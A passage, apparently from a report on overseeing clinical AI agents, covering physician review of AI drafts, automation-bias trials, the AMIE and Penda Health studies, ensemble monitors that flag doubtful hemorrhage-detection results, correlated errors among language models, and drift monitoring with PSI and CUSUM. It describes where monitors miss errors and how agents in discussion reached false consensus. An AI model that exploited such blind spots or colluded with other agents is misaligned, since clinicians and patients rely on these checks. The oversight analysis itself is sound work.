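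The agent did not seem to save effort either. The physicians rated it 1.7 out of 5 for reducing their workload, and blamed a poor interface that was separate from their reporting software. The trial's outcomes did not include time per report.

The paper is also unclear about which form of review the trial tested. According to the methods section, the AI wrote a draft and the physician revised it, but the abstract describes combining the AI's draft with the physician's independent findings. If the physicians had already formed a view from the test, the trial tested something closer to independent judgment than to approval, and a reviewer who sees only the draft might do worse.

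The physicians also removed most of the AI's recommendations, although the researchers counted only 0.1 per report as irrelevant. Some were relevant but generic, such as weight loss for every patient with a body mass index over 30. Reviewers can discard useful advice along with unnecessary advice, and the quality score did not measure this loss.

Less experienced reviewers may gain more from an AI draft. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts wrote higher-quality reports than juniors who started from scratch (4.36 against 4.12). The juniors who benefited were less able to catch the AI's errors on their own, but a senior radiologist then checked and finalized every report.

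### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence should have overruled it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered a randomized trial, *Trust or Verify?*, to measure it in physicians who use a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

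Physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the correct-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

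The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, and both groups had correct advice on three of them. If the whole loss came from the other three, it averaged about 28 points on those. Some of it may not be automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice on every case and may have scored higher partly because that advice helped. A third group without any AI would have separated the two effects. The trial does show that 20 hours of training was not enough, but it can't show how much the training helped because it included no untrained physicians.

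Some of the same researchers then tested a change to the interface in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a colored traffic light based on the average judgment of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement is encouraging, but the interval includes small effects, and the trial can't show which cue made the difference. The accuracy figure would be easy to add to any screen, but the traffic light requires running three more models on every case.

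Experience gives clinicians only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

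*Black Box Warning* cites an older example, closer to stroke care, from a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulation.

No published experiment seems to have given neurologists or EEG readers deliberately wrong AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a 2026 review, recommends automated EEG reading as a second reader or triage tool, but calls for prospective studies of reading time and the burden of false alerts. An experiment with deliberately wrong advice would need a carefully chosen reference standard, because a reader who rejects the software's finding may be wrong. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* notes that a single person usually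 reads an EEG, although experts vary substantially in diagnosing status epilepticus from recordings with fewer electrodes than usual.

### Physician sign-off in the AMIE study

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), Google tested a full approval workflow with its medical chatbot AMIE, using actors as patients in 60 scenarios. AMIE took each patient's history by text chat but was not allowed to give medical advice. It then drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and a plan. An overseeing physician reviewed both beside the full transcript, could edit them, and had to either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced physicians did the same tasks as AMIE under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians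 did not know who had taken the history.

The overseers sent AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They needed about 40% less time than physicians had spent on full consultations by text in an earlier study. The saving is only approximate because the times come from different studies.

Independent physicians judged that the overseer's edits to AMIE's drafts improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. They also judged that the overseer had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. When a human had written the draft, edits tended to improve the diagnosis. One likely reason is that AMIE's first diagnosis was already right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the less experienced physicians, so an edit was less likely to correct an error and more likely to introduce one.

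Vedadi and colleagues offer other explanations. The overseers had no specific training for the task, and they may have disagreed with the raters about what makes a good note. The overseers did consistently correct invented details, and their edits improved the plans for follow-up. The study shows that an overseer's signature and edits are poor evidence that a recommendation has become safer, but it doesn't show that review is useless.

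Two of the practical problems would matter in neurology. AMIE's notes were longer than the human interviewers' notes, and the physicians found them hard work to review. The physicians also wanted more ways to contact the patient. A neurologist who doubts a recorded time of onset needs to phone whoever found the patient, which is harder with a screen that offers only "send" or "follow up".

### A safety net at Penda Health

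In the reverse arrangement, the clinician decides first and a language model comments afterwards. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied this with real patients in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, which evaluates AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. As a clinician finished each part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reviewed it in the background and marked it green for no concern, yellow for comments that were optional to read, or red for a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge. The clinician could still leave the decision unchanged.

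Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study's headline count is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know about the tool rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to one error avoided in about every 14 visits.

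The software alone did not achieve this. At first, 35 to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same as in the group where the tool ran silently. Penda then sped up the tool's responses, coached clinicians individually and told them how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20%, but stayed at 40% in the silent group. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance.

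The timing of the check also mattered. In early tests, the tool checked the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to retract. A stroke team would face the same problem if a warning arrived after the neurologist had told the family that treatment was about to start.

At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that may be due to chance. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Raters judged the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in documentation. Raters who scored the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and its employees were among the authors.

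Penda's data also bear on whether to give only flagged cases a second reading. Raters found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the final treatment rating was red, 54.0% where it was yellow and 33.6% where it was green. The ratings are clearly informative, but a specialist who reviewed only the red cases would miss the errors in a third of the green ones.

A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. An infant in the AI group died after the tool issued several red warnings about breathing and oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when warnings did not always appear, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw the warnings in this case.

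The study did not compare AI Consult with approval of AI-written proposals, so it can't show which order is better. It does show that clinicians can benefit from a model while still making their own decisions, though using it added about three minutes per visit.

### Trust and accuracy

Clinicians can become more confident in an agent even when it is wrong. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, asked three physicians to compare OpenAI's o3 model with and without tools on 315 exam-style cases with images. The version with tools could search the literature, analyze images and use calculators, and its steps were visible. The physicians preferred its reasoning in 84.1% of all cases and 89.6% of treatment cases, most often because it cited literature and guidelines.

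Only 110 of that version's 315 answers (34.9%) were correct. The physicians preferred its reasoning in 265 cases, so at least 155 of the preferred explanations led to a wrong answer. The better of two explanations can still be wrong, but an agent that displays its searches and sources may persuade a reviewer for reasons that have little to do with whether the treatment is right.

The physicians were better at judging the final answers. They ranked answers from three models by how willing they would be to adopt them, and put the tool-using version first in 105 of the 110 cases where it was right and in 49 of the 205 where it was wrong. Even so, 32% of its 154 first-place answers were wrong. The model dates from 2025, and current ones are more accurate. They would give fewer wrong answers, but physicians wouldn't necessarily be better at recognizing the ones that remain.

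Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness. In the nerve and muscle trial, physicians gave the AI 4.0 out of 5 for improving the quality of their reports, but the blinded specialists found no improvement. Overseers in the AMIE study preferred working with AMIE's drafts, although their edits made the diagnosis worse more often than better. To find out whether review works, a hospital has to count both the wrong proposals reviewers stop and the correct ones they make wrong.

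### The reviewer's workload

The time that review takes is easy to estimate. If an agent makes N recommendations a day, clinicians review a share r of them, and each review takes m minutes, then

hours per day = N × r × m / 60

Suppose the agent in a large epilepsy service makes 80 recommendations a day, and the service uses the gate from the earlier example, which blocked 105 of every 1,000 proposals. Approving a proposal from a one-page form takes 4 minutes (an invented figure). A full review includes reading the EEG. According to *Moving the field forward*, an epilepsy specialist takes a median of 13 minutes to read and report a routine recording, with a range of 5 minutes to an hour. Adding 2 minutes for the notes brings a full review to 15 minutes.

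| Form of review | Cases per day | Minutes per case | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every proposal from a form | 80 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Judge every case independently first | 80 | 15 | 20.0 |
| Second reading of blocked cases | 8.4 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Next-day review of one in ten unblocked cases | 7.2 | 15 | 1.8 |

How much of the 20 hours is extra work depends on whether neurologists already read every EEG. If they do, recording an opinion before they see the agent's proposal adds very little work. A service that bought the agent because it has too few neurologists doesn't have those hours and will have to rely on the gate.

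Second readings take only 2.1 hours, but they don't catch the wrong proposals that the gate passes. In the earlier example, 40 of every 1,000 proposals were wrong and still passed, which is about three a day here. The next-day review would find one of these roughly every three days, after the patient had gone home with a prescription.

Clinician approval covers every case, but it takes so much time that managers are tempted to shorten the reviews. If the service can spare only two hours a day for 80 proposals, each gets 90 seconds. In that time a neurologist can check a dose against the patient's weight but can't read an EEG, and the records would still show all 80 proposals as approved.

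### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Review becomes harder as the agent gets better. In the earlier example of a better agent, with only 2% of its proposals wrong, 8 of the 939 proposals that pass the gate are wrong, or about 0.9%. A neurologist who reviews 20 a day would see a wrong one about every six working days, after more than a hundred correct ones. She could approve everything unread and be right about 99% of the time. Careful reading takes time and rarely turns up an error, so it gradually comes to seem like a waste.

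The experiments on automation bias didn't test reviewers who had seen months of correct proposals. Half of the advice given to the misled physicians in Pakistan was wrong, and the radiologists saw only ten correct suggestions before the first errors could appear. In the nerve and muscle trial, the drafts had so many faults that the physicians had good reason to check them. Reviewers might do worse after months of correct proposals, though a real patient may make them more careful than a written case does.

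Let e be the share of proposals that are wrong when they reach the reviewer, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and d the share of correct proposals that the reviewer makes wrong. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d

We first assume that d is zero. If 4.5% of proposals are wrong and an alert reviewer corrects 80% of them, 0.9% of proposals remain wrong. If a better agent lowers e to 1.5% but the reviewer becomes less alert and corrects only 40% of the errors, 0.9% still remain wrong, so patients are no better off.

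The second term matters more as e falls. Review reduces the number of errors only if

d < ec / (1 − e)

With e at 0.85% and c at 60%, the limit is about 0.5%, so a reviewer who wrongly changed more than one in 200 correct proposals would add more errors than she removed. The AMIE study suggests this pattern for diagnoses, where the overseers had good drafts to work with.

Counting errors treats them all as equal, but some do more harm than others. Preventing one dangerous thrombolysis may be worth several needless switches between two suitable seizure drugs. A low error rate is therefore a reason to focus review on cases where a mistake would do the most harm and the reviewer has information that the agent lacks, but it is not in itself a reason to drop review.

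The hospital also needs to know c and d, which it can't learn from approval records. It could estimate them by hiding the agent's proposal in one in 20 cases, chosen at random, until the neurologist has made her own decision. In the epilepsy service, that would be four cases a day, or one hour of full review. Comparing her first decision with the one she makes after seeing the proposal shows how often the proposal changes her mind. The hospital would then need a second specialist's judgment, or the patient's later course, to establish whether she was right to change it.

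## Flagging doubtful outputs case by case with independent models

A second specialist's opinion, or the patient's later course, usually comes too late to prevent a wrong treatment. To get a warning in time, a hospital has to identify doubtful outputs without knowing the right answer. It often can't see how a commercial product reached its result either, since the vendor may not disclose the training data or design and the software may return only "bleeding" or "no bleeding". Most methods for estimating a model's uncertainty need its training data, internal settings or intermediate results, so they don't work on such products.

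Comparing a product's output with those of independently trained models can flag a doubtful result without anyone looking inside the product or knowing the correct answer. Suppose a product reports no bleeding on a stroke patient's scan, but five other models trained separately on the same task all report bleeding. The scan clearly needs another look. This works only if the models make different mistakes, because their agreement means little if they all fail on the same scans.

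### How the Stanford monitor works

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, describe the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), developed at Stanford. It monitors software that looks for intracranial hemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull, on CT scans. That software is not a language-model agent, but a stroke agent might rely on its result when it proposes thrombolysis. The monitor works like this:

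1. Researchers train five sub-models to detect bleeding. The Stanford group used 18,370 labeled scans from a public competition and five networks from two design families.
2. Each new scan goes to the product and to the sub-models, which answer yes or no without access to the product's answer.
3. Software counts how many of the five agree with the product.
4. Fixed thresholds turn the count into increased, similar or decreased confidence in the product's result.

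| Product's result | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 5 of 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleeding | 5 of 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

The radiologist sees the confidence level as a green, yellow or red signal while reading the scan. Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* quotes Akshay Chaudhari, one of the developers, on the advantage over earlier methods, which compared the product's output with the radiologist's finished report and so could only work afterwards. When confidence is reduced, the radiologist can ignore the product and read the scan as usual.

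Error detection generally improved as the researchers added sub-models, up to four or five. More training data also helped, but the benefit began to level off at around 10,000 scans.

### The test on 2,919 scans

Fang and colleagues ran the monitor on 2,919 scans from their own institution, alongside a product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The error rates below are calculated from their counts. In the paper, "partial agreement" includes scans on which no sub-model agreed with the product.

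| Agreement with the product | Product right | Product wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (5 of 5) | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| Partial (0 to 4 of 5) | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |
| All scans | 2,327 | 592 | 20.3% |

The product was about four times as likely to be wrong when at least one sub-model disagreed, so disagreement is a useful signal. But no sub-model disagreed in 138 of the 592 errors (23%). Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes these missed errors as a small minority, 4% of cases. That percentage is of all scans, most of which the product read correctly.

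The 138 errors also show that the models were far from independent. If each sub-model had independently repeated half of the product's errors, all five would have repeated only about 3% of them, or 18 scans. The actual failures mostly involved very small bleeds or features that resemble bleeding, such as calcium deposits and tumors. The five sub-models shared their training data, and Fang and colleagues don't know whether the vendor used the same scans.

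Most of the product's errors were missed bleeds. It missed bleeding on 532 of the 1,315 scans that showed it, a sensitivity of only 60%, and wrongly reported bleeding on 60 of the other 1,604. When it reported no bleeding and all five sub-models agreed, it was still wrong on 117 of 964 scans, or 12%.

That 12% would be alarming before thrombolysis, but 45% of the test scans showed bleeding, far more than in most hospital departments. If 5% of patients had a bleed, then at the same sensitivity and specificity, about 2.2% of all "no bleeding" results would be wrong, and about 0.9% of those with full agreement.

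### Accuracy gains and false alarms

Fang and colleagues resampled the scans to estimate results at three prevalences (the share of patients who have a bleed). They assumed radiologists would correct every error flagged by a decreased-confidence warning. A false alarm is one of these warnings on a correct result.

The published accuracy gains and false-alarm rates are hard to compare directly. Each gain is relative to the product's accuracy on that type of result, while the false-alarm rates match the raw counts only if they are read as shares of all scans. The "errors corrected" column below therefore converts the gains into shares of all scans.

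| Product's result | Prevalence | Relative gain in accuracy | Errors corrected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 30% | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.89% |
| Bleeding | 15% | 11% | 1.0% | 0.45% |
| Bleeding | 5% | 38% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| No bleeding | 30% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| No bleeding | 15% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| No bleeding | 5% | 0.41% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The 38% gain looks large because only about 46% of the product's "bleeding" results are right at 5% prevalence. The corrections raise this to about 63%. Fang and colleagues say the gains for "bleeding" results outweigh the false alarms at 30% prevalence too, but as shares of all scans the two are about equal.

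For "no bleeding" results, the benefit disappears as bleeds become rarer. There are fewer missed bleeds to find and more correct results that can trigger a false alarm. If π is the prevalence, the figures in the table imply roughly

errors corrected = 0.076 × π

false alarms = 0.015 × (1 − π)

When about one patient in six has a bleed, a radiologist would recheck about one correct result for each missed bleed found. At 5% prevalence, the radiologist would recheck almost four correct results for each one found.

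The extra work may still be worthwhile before thrombolysis, when a missed bleed does far more harm than a second look at the scan. It is harder to justify for a routine outpatient scan.

The bigger problem is how few of the missed bleeds trigger a warning. The monitor warns about a "no bleeding" result only if all five sub-models disagree with it, which happened for roughly 100 of the 532 missed bleeds. A warning whenever any sub-model disagreed would have covered 415 of them, but it would also have raised false alarms on 697 of the 1,544 correct "no bleeding" results (45%). A hospital could limit this stricter setting to patients who might get thrombolysis.

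It would also need to measure its own prevalence. Fang and colleagues link the 30% figure to emergency patients, but in their own count of 8,935 scans, prevalence was 6.5% in the emergency unit, 9.1% among outpatients and 34.8% among inpatients. Emergency stroke patients are therefore closer to the 5% rows, where warnings about "no bleeding" results produce the most false alarms.

### Use since the test

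No published report seems to describe the monitor in live clinical use. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, May 2026) still relied on the retrospective test. It also reports that performance differed by gender, age and race, and that each new task needs its own labeled data.

The same laboratory has since tried a different method, which Carey describes in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*, a report on a December 2025 conference presentation. A model measures how much each new scan differs from scans on which a vendor's product had correctly found no bleeding, and it attaches a warning to unusual scans. These warnings raised the sensitivity of bleeding detection from 64% to 75%, or to 81% with a stricter threshold, with moderate increases in false positives. The model needs no structured labels for training, so it might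 be easier to extend to other products.

### Comparing treatment recommendations

A bleeding detector gives one of two answers, but a treatment question may have several acceptable ones. If an agent proposes levetiracetam for a patient with epilepsy and another model proposes valproate, both may be reasonable. A monitor that required identical text from both models would raise warnings constantly.

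Language models often disagree even on a simpler question. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) compared three models on whether to make a clinical decision, ask for more information or defer. Pairs of models chose differently in 34 to 62% of cases, which is far too often for disagreement to be a useful warning.

One solution is to compare drugs at several levels of detail. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on cancer treatment and scored regimens by exact drug, drug class and broader family. In epilepsy, carbamazepine and the closely related oxcarbazepine could count as a partial match. But alteplase and tenecteplase would also match by class, so the gate would still need its dose rule for each drug.

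Each model could use the patient's record to fill in the form from the rule-based gate, and software could compare the facts first, then the drug choices. If one model records the woman's anticoagulant as active and another records it as stopped, a clinician can check the notes. If the models agree on the facts but choose different drugs from a list of acceptable ones, no warning is necessary.

The other models should work without access to the agent's proposal or its summary. In a colonoscopy study, *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, Gupta and Singla (2026) used a second model to detect when software had outlined a polyp badly. Working separately from the first model mattered more than having a different design. A separately trained copy of the first model's design reached an AUC of 0.923, and a different design reached 0.960.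 A third model with a very different design that was given a box drawn around the first model's outline reached only 0.863.

Agents can also lose their independence when they discuss a case. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 cases in which several language-model agents discussed a medical question. In 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views at some point instead of rechecking the evidence. In 5%, the group overruled a correct minority. A hospital should therefore count how many models agree before any discussion and show the clinician which ones disagreed.

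### Shared errors between language models

Language models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

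Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a group of models provides:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

When n models agree, they provide about as much evidence as n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are independent, 1 if they always coincide). GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better and were right 91 to 93% of the time. Their ρ was 0.56, so agreement among all three provided about as much evidence as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent models.

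The task wasn't medical, so the correlation may be higher or lower for stroke treatment. Small open models shared far fewer errors with the leading models (a correlation of 0.07). A weaker model might therefore catch mistakes that a second leading model would repeat, but also raise more false alarms.

Asking one model several times gives even less assurance. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers from a small model for each medical exam question. All eight agreed from the start on 746 questions in one set, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. (Bayesian prompt averaging has a similar weakness because all its prompts go to one model.)

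Wang and colleagues then tested whether unanimous answers would change when the model read opposing evidence. The model wrote search queries for documents that might contradict its answer, read the results, and answered eight more times. Across three sets of questions, 14.0 to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3 to 5.5% of the correct ones. At those rates, 14 to 27 wrong answers and 21 to 36 correct ones would change among the 746 questions. The test therefore finds some shared errors but misses most. It also took a median of 114 seconds per question, a significant delay in a stroke emergency. The researchers tested only multiple-choice questions and small models, so it's unclear how well the method would work for treatment recommendations.

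In *From Small to Large* (2026), a majority vote among twelve models answered 88.0% of medical questions correctly, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. Several models can still provide a useful warning even if their combined answer is no more accurate than the best model's, because a monitor only has to identify cases where the agent's answer is more likely to be wrong.

The closest clinical test of such a warning is the second automation-bias trial, which used a traffic light based on three other models but could not isolate the light's effect. No published study seems to have tested an equivalent of the Stanford monitor on a neurological agent's treatment recommendations.

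A hospital could start with past cases in which specialists have already identified the agent's errors. It would run the other models on the original records and measure the share of those errors that they all repeated. That share was 23% for the bleeding detector, and it could be higher for language models with similar training.

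## Detecting a decline in performance across many patients

Comparing models can flag one doubtful output, but a hospital also has to find out whether its agent makes more mistakes than it used to. Suppose an agent normally gets 5 of every 100 proposals wrong, and this month it gets 8 of 100 wrong. Chance alone would produce 8 or more errors about one time in eight, so the increase may be due to chance, or a software update may have made the agent worse. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) calls ordinary fluctuation common-cause variation, and a change with a specific source special-cause variation. Good monitoring detects real changes quickly without raising too many false alarms.

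### A monitoring plan for an epilepsy agent

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that Stanford Health Care uses. It covers system integrity (whether the software runs and receives its data), performance (whether the output stays accurate as patients and medical practice change), and impact (whether the system still benefits clinicians and patients). Each system has a written plan that specifies the metrics, when to review them, who must act when they change, and what that person must do.

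The table below applies this template to an agent that proposes antiseizure drugs. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some organizations make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each system, and the plan uses the same three roles. The plan's limits are illustrative, except for the 0.25 limit and the 10-point gap, which *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* suggests as alert levels.

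| Part | Metric | Review | Responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Share of visits with a proposal, and share of proposals that cite an EEG report | Daily | IT professional | If either falls by a fifth, tell clinicians and trace the missing data |
| System integrity | Answers to 100 past cases that specialists have already judged | Weekly and after every update | Data scientist | If new errors appear, return to the previous version |
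| Performance | Mix of ages, seizure types and current drugs | Monthly | Data scientist | If the stability index exceeds 0.25, score extra cases from the group that grew |
| Performance | Errors in ten randomly chosen proposals a week | Weekly | Neurologist | If the error chart raises an alarm, send every proposal to a specialist until someone finds the cause |
| Performance | Accuracy in children, older adults and women who could become pregnant | Quarterly | Neurologist | If a group is more than 10 points worse, stop using the agent for that group |
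| Impact | Seizure frequency, emergency visits, side effects and time per visit | Every six months | Neurologist | If nothing has improved, consider removing the agent |

The plan monitors proposals for women who could become pregnant separately because valproate can harm a fetus. A growing number of unsuitable valproate proposals could go unnoticed in an overall error rate.

A confirmed decline should also go into the hospital's safety reporting system. Duke-Margolis (2026) cites US guidance from 2025 that counts degraded performance of an AI tool as a patient safety event.

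### System integrity

The simplest metric is how often the software runs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms it developed in-house, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Automated alerts report technical failures every day. Each week, staff look at how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed and whether the scans had changed. They review each algorithm with its users once a year.

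The number of weekly runs of one algorithm, which maps nerve fibers in the brain from MRI scans, suddenly fell to zero. Someone had altered the description attached to the scans, so the software that sends them to the algorithm no longer recognized them. The algorithm itself had not changed. Staff ran it on request until they corrected the routing rules. Before Mayo expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such problems only when a radiologist reported missing results.

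An epilepsy agent could lose its data in the same way if the hospital renamed a type of note or a laboratory test. The failure might be harder to notice, because a language model can still write a fluent proposal without the EEG report. The plan therefore counts how many proposals cite an EEG report.

Another Mayo algorithm outlines the carotid arteries and the circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain. It began to fail on some scans, and staff had to draw those outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 minutes to 44. The failures looked unrelated when staff reported them, and only the annual review revealed that most came from the large images and thin slices of a new type of CT scanner. Mayo excluded such scans and began developing a new model. The running average failure rate had stayed below 5% while the monthly rate rose through much of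 2024, so a hospital that looked only at the average would have missed the trend.

In these examples, the software stopped or failed visibly. Cook and colleagues report no trend in accuracy, and an algorithm can run on every scan and still produce wrong results.

A supplier's update can make an agent less accurate without stopping it, and the model's name may stay the same, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6. Rerunning a fixed set of cases solves part of this problem. Duke Health adopted this method for Scout, a language-model tool that answers questions about a patient by searching their record and citing it. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues describe how clinicians first judge the tool's output for each new use. Those cases then join a reference set, which staff rerun after the model or prompt changes.

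However, a fixed set of cases tests the agent only against past patients and guidelines. If the hospital starts to treat a new group of patients, the agent could keep a perfect score on the old cases while making mistakes on the new ones.

### Changed inputs and changed accuracy

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, separate two questions that hospitals often confuse. One is whether the data have changed. If P₀ is the distribution of the data before deployment and P₁ the distribution now, the test starts from the assumption that

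P₀ = P₁

and looks for evidence against it. The other question is whether the system has become worse. If M₀ and M₁ are its accuracy then and now, and τ is the largest decline the hospital would tolerate, the test starts from

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

The tolerance is necessary because a large enough sample would make even a trivial decline statistically significant.

Either change can happen without the other. If an epilepsy clinic begins to see more older adults, the inputs change, which Dolin and colleagues call covariate shift, but the agent may perform just as well for them. The carbamazepine shortage described earlier is an example of concept drift. The patients stay the same but the right proposal changes, so a monitor that tracks only patients' characteristics can't detect it.

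A common measure of changed inputs is the population stability index (PSI). The hospital divides patients into groups and compares each group's earlier share, aᵢ, with its current share, bᵢ:

PSI = Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ln(bᵢ / aᵢ)

Suppose children fall from 30% of patients to 20%, adults under 60 fall from 50% to 40%, and older adults rise from 20% to 40%. The three terms are 0.041, 0.022 and 0.139, so the PSI is 0.20, which is below the alert level of 0.25 even though the share of older adults has doubled. Older adults often take other drugs that interact with antiseizure medication, so a neurologist might well want to know about this change. The alert level is a convention, and the hospital could set a lower one for groups in which errors are more dangerous.

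An input alert is therefore a reason to check accuracy, not proof of a decline. Its advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the right answers. Dolin and colleagues limit their argument to models that predict a diagnosis or a risk, and exclude language models. An agent that reads free text has no simple list of inputs to compare, but a hospital could apply the same tests to the structured form fields that the agent fills in for the verification gate.

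### Counting errors with CUSUM

If specialists judge a sample of the agent's proposals, the hospital can track errors with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from industrial quality control. The chart keeps a running score, S, which starts at zero and changes after each judged case:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + w_t)

The weight w_t depends on whether the proposal was wrong:

w_t = ln(p₁ / p₀) after an error

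w_t = ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) after a correct proposal

Here p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ is the higher rate that the hospital wants to detect. Each weight measures how much better the higher rate explains the result than the normal rate does. When S reaches a threshold, h, the chart raises an alarm. Because S can't fall below zero, a long run of correct proposals can't push it so low that it hides a later decline.

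With p₀ = 5% and p₁ = 10%, an error adds 0.693 and a correct proposal subtracts 0.054, so about 13 correct proposals cancel out one error. The table covers 19 invented cases.

| Case | Result | S after the case or cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Correct | 0 |
| 5 | Error | 0.69 |
| 6 to 11 | Correct | 0.37 |
| 12 | Error | 1.06 |
| 13 and 14 | Correct | 0.95 |
| 15 | Error | 1.65 |
| 16 to 18 | Correct | 1.48 |
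| 19 | Error | 2.18 |

The chart raises an alarm at case 19 if the threshold is 2, but a threshold of 3 would require at least two more errors. Four errors in 19 cases is far above 5%, but it could still be chance. The threshold determines how much evidence the hospital needs before it acts.

The next table gives the average results for this rule if the chart starts at zero. The times apply if specialists judge ten cases a week.

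| Threshold | Cases until a false alarm, at a 5% error rate | Cases until a true alarm, at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370 (8 to 9 months) | 66 (7 weeks) |
| 3 | 1,270 (2.4 years) | 111 (11 weeks) |
| 4 | 3,770 (7 years) | 158 (16 weeks) |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 makes false alarms ten times rarer but more than doubles the delay. The delay can affect many patients. In the earlier example of an epilepsy service with 80 recommendations a day, 11 weeks at a 10% error rate would produce about 220 more wrong proposals than usual, although gates and clinicians might stop some of them. A false alarm requires an investigation and perhaps a few days of extra specialist review. A threshold of 2 therefore seems reasonable for this agent, unless false alarms become so common that staff stop investigating them.

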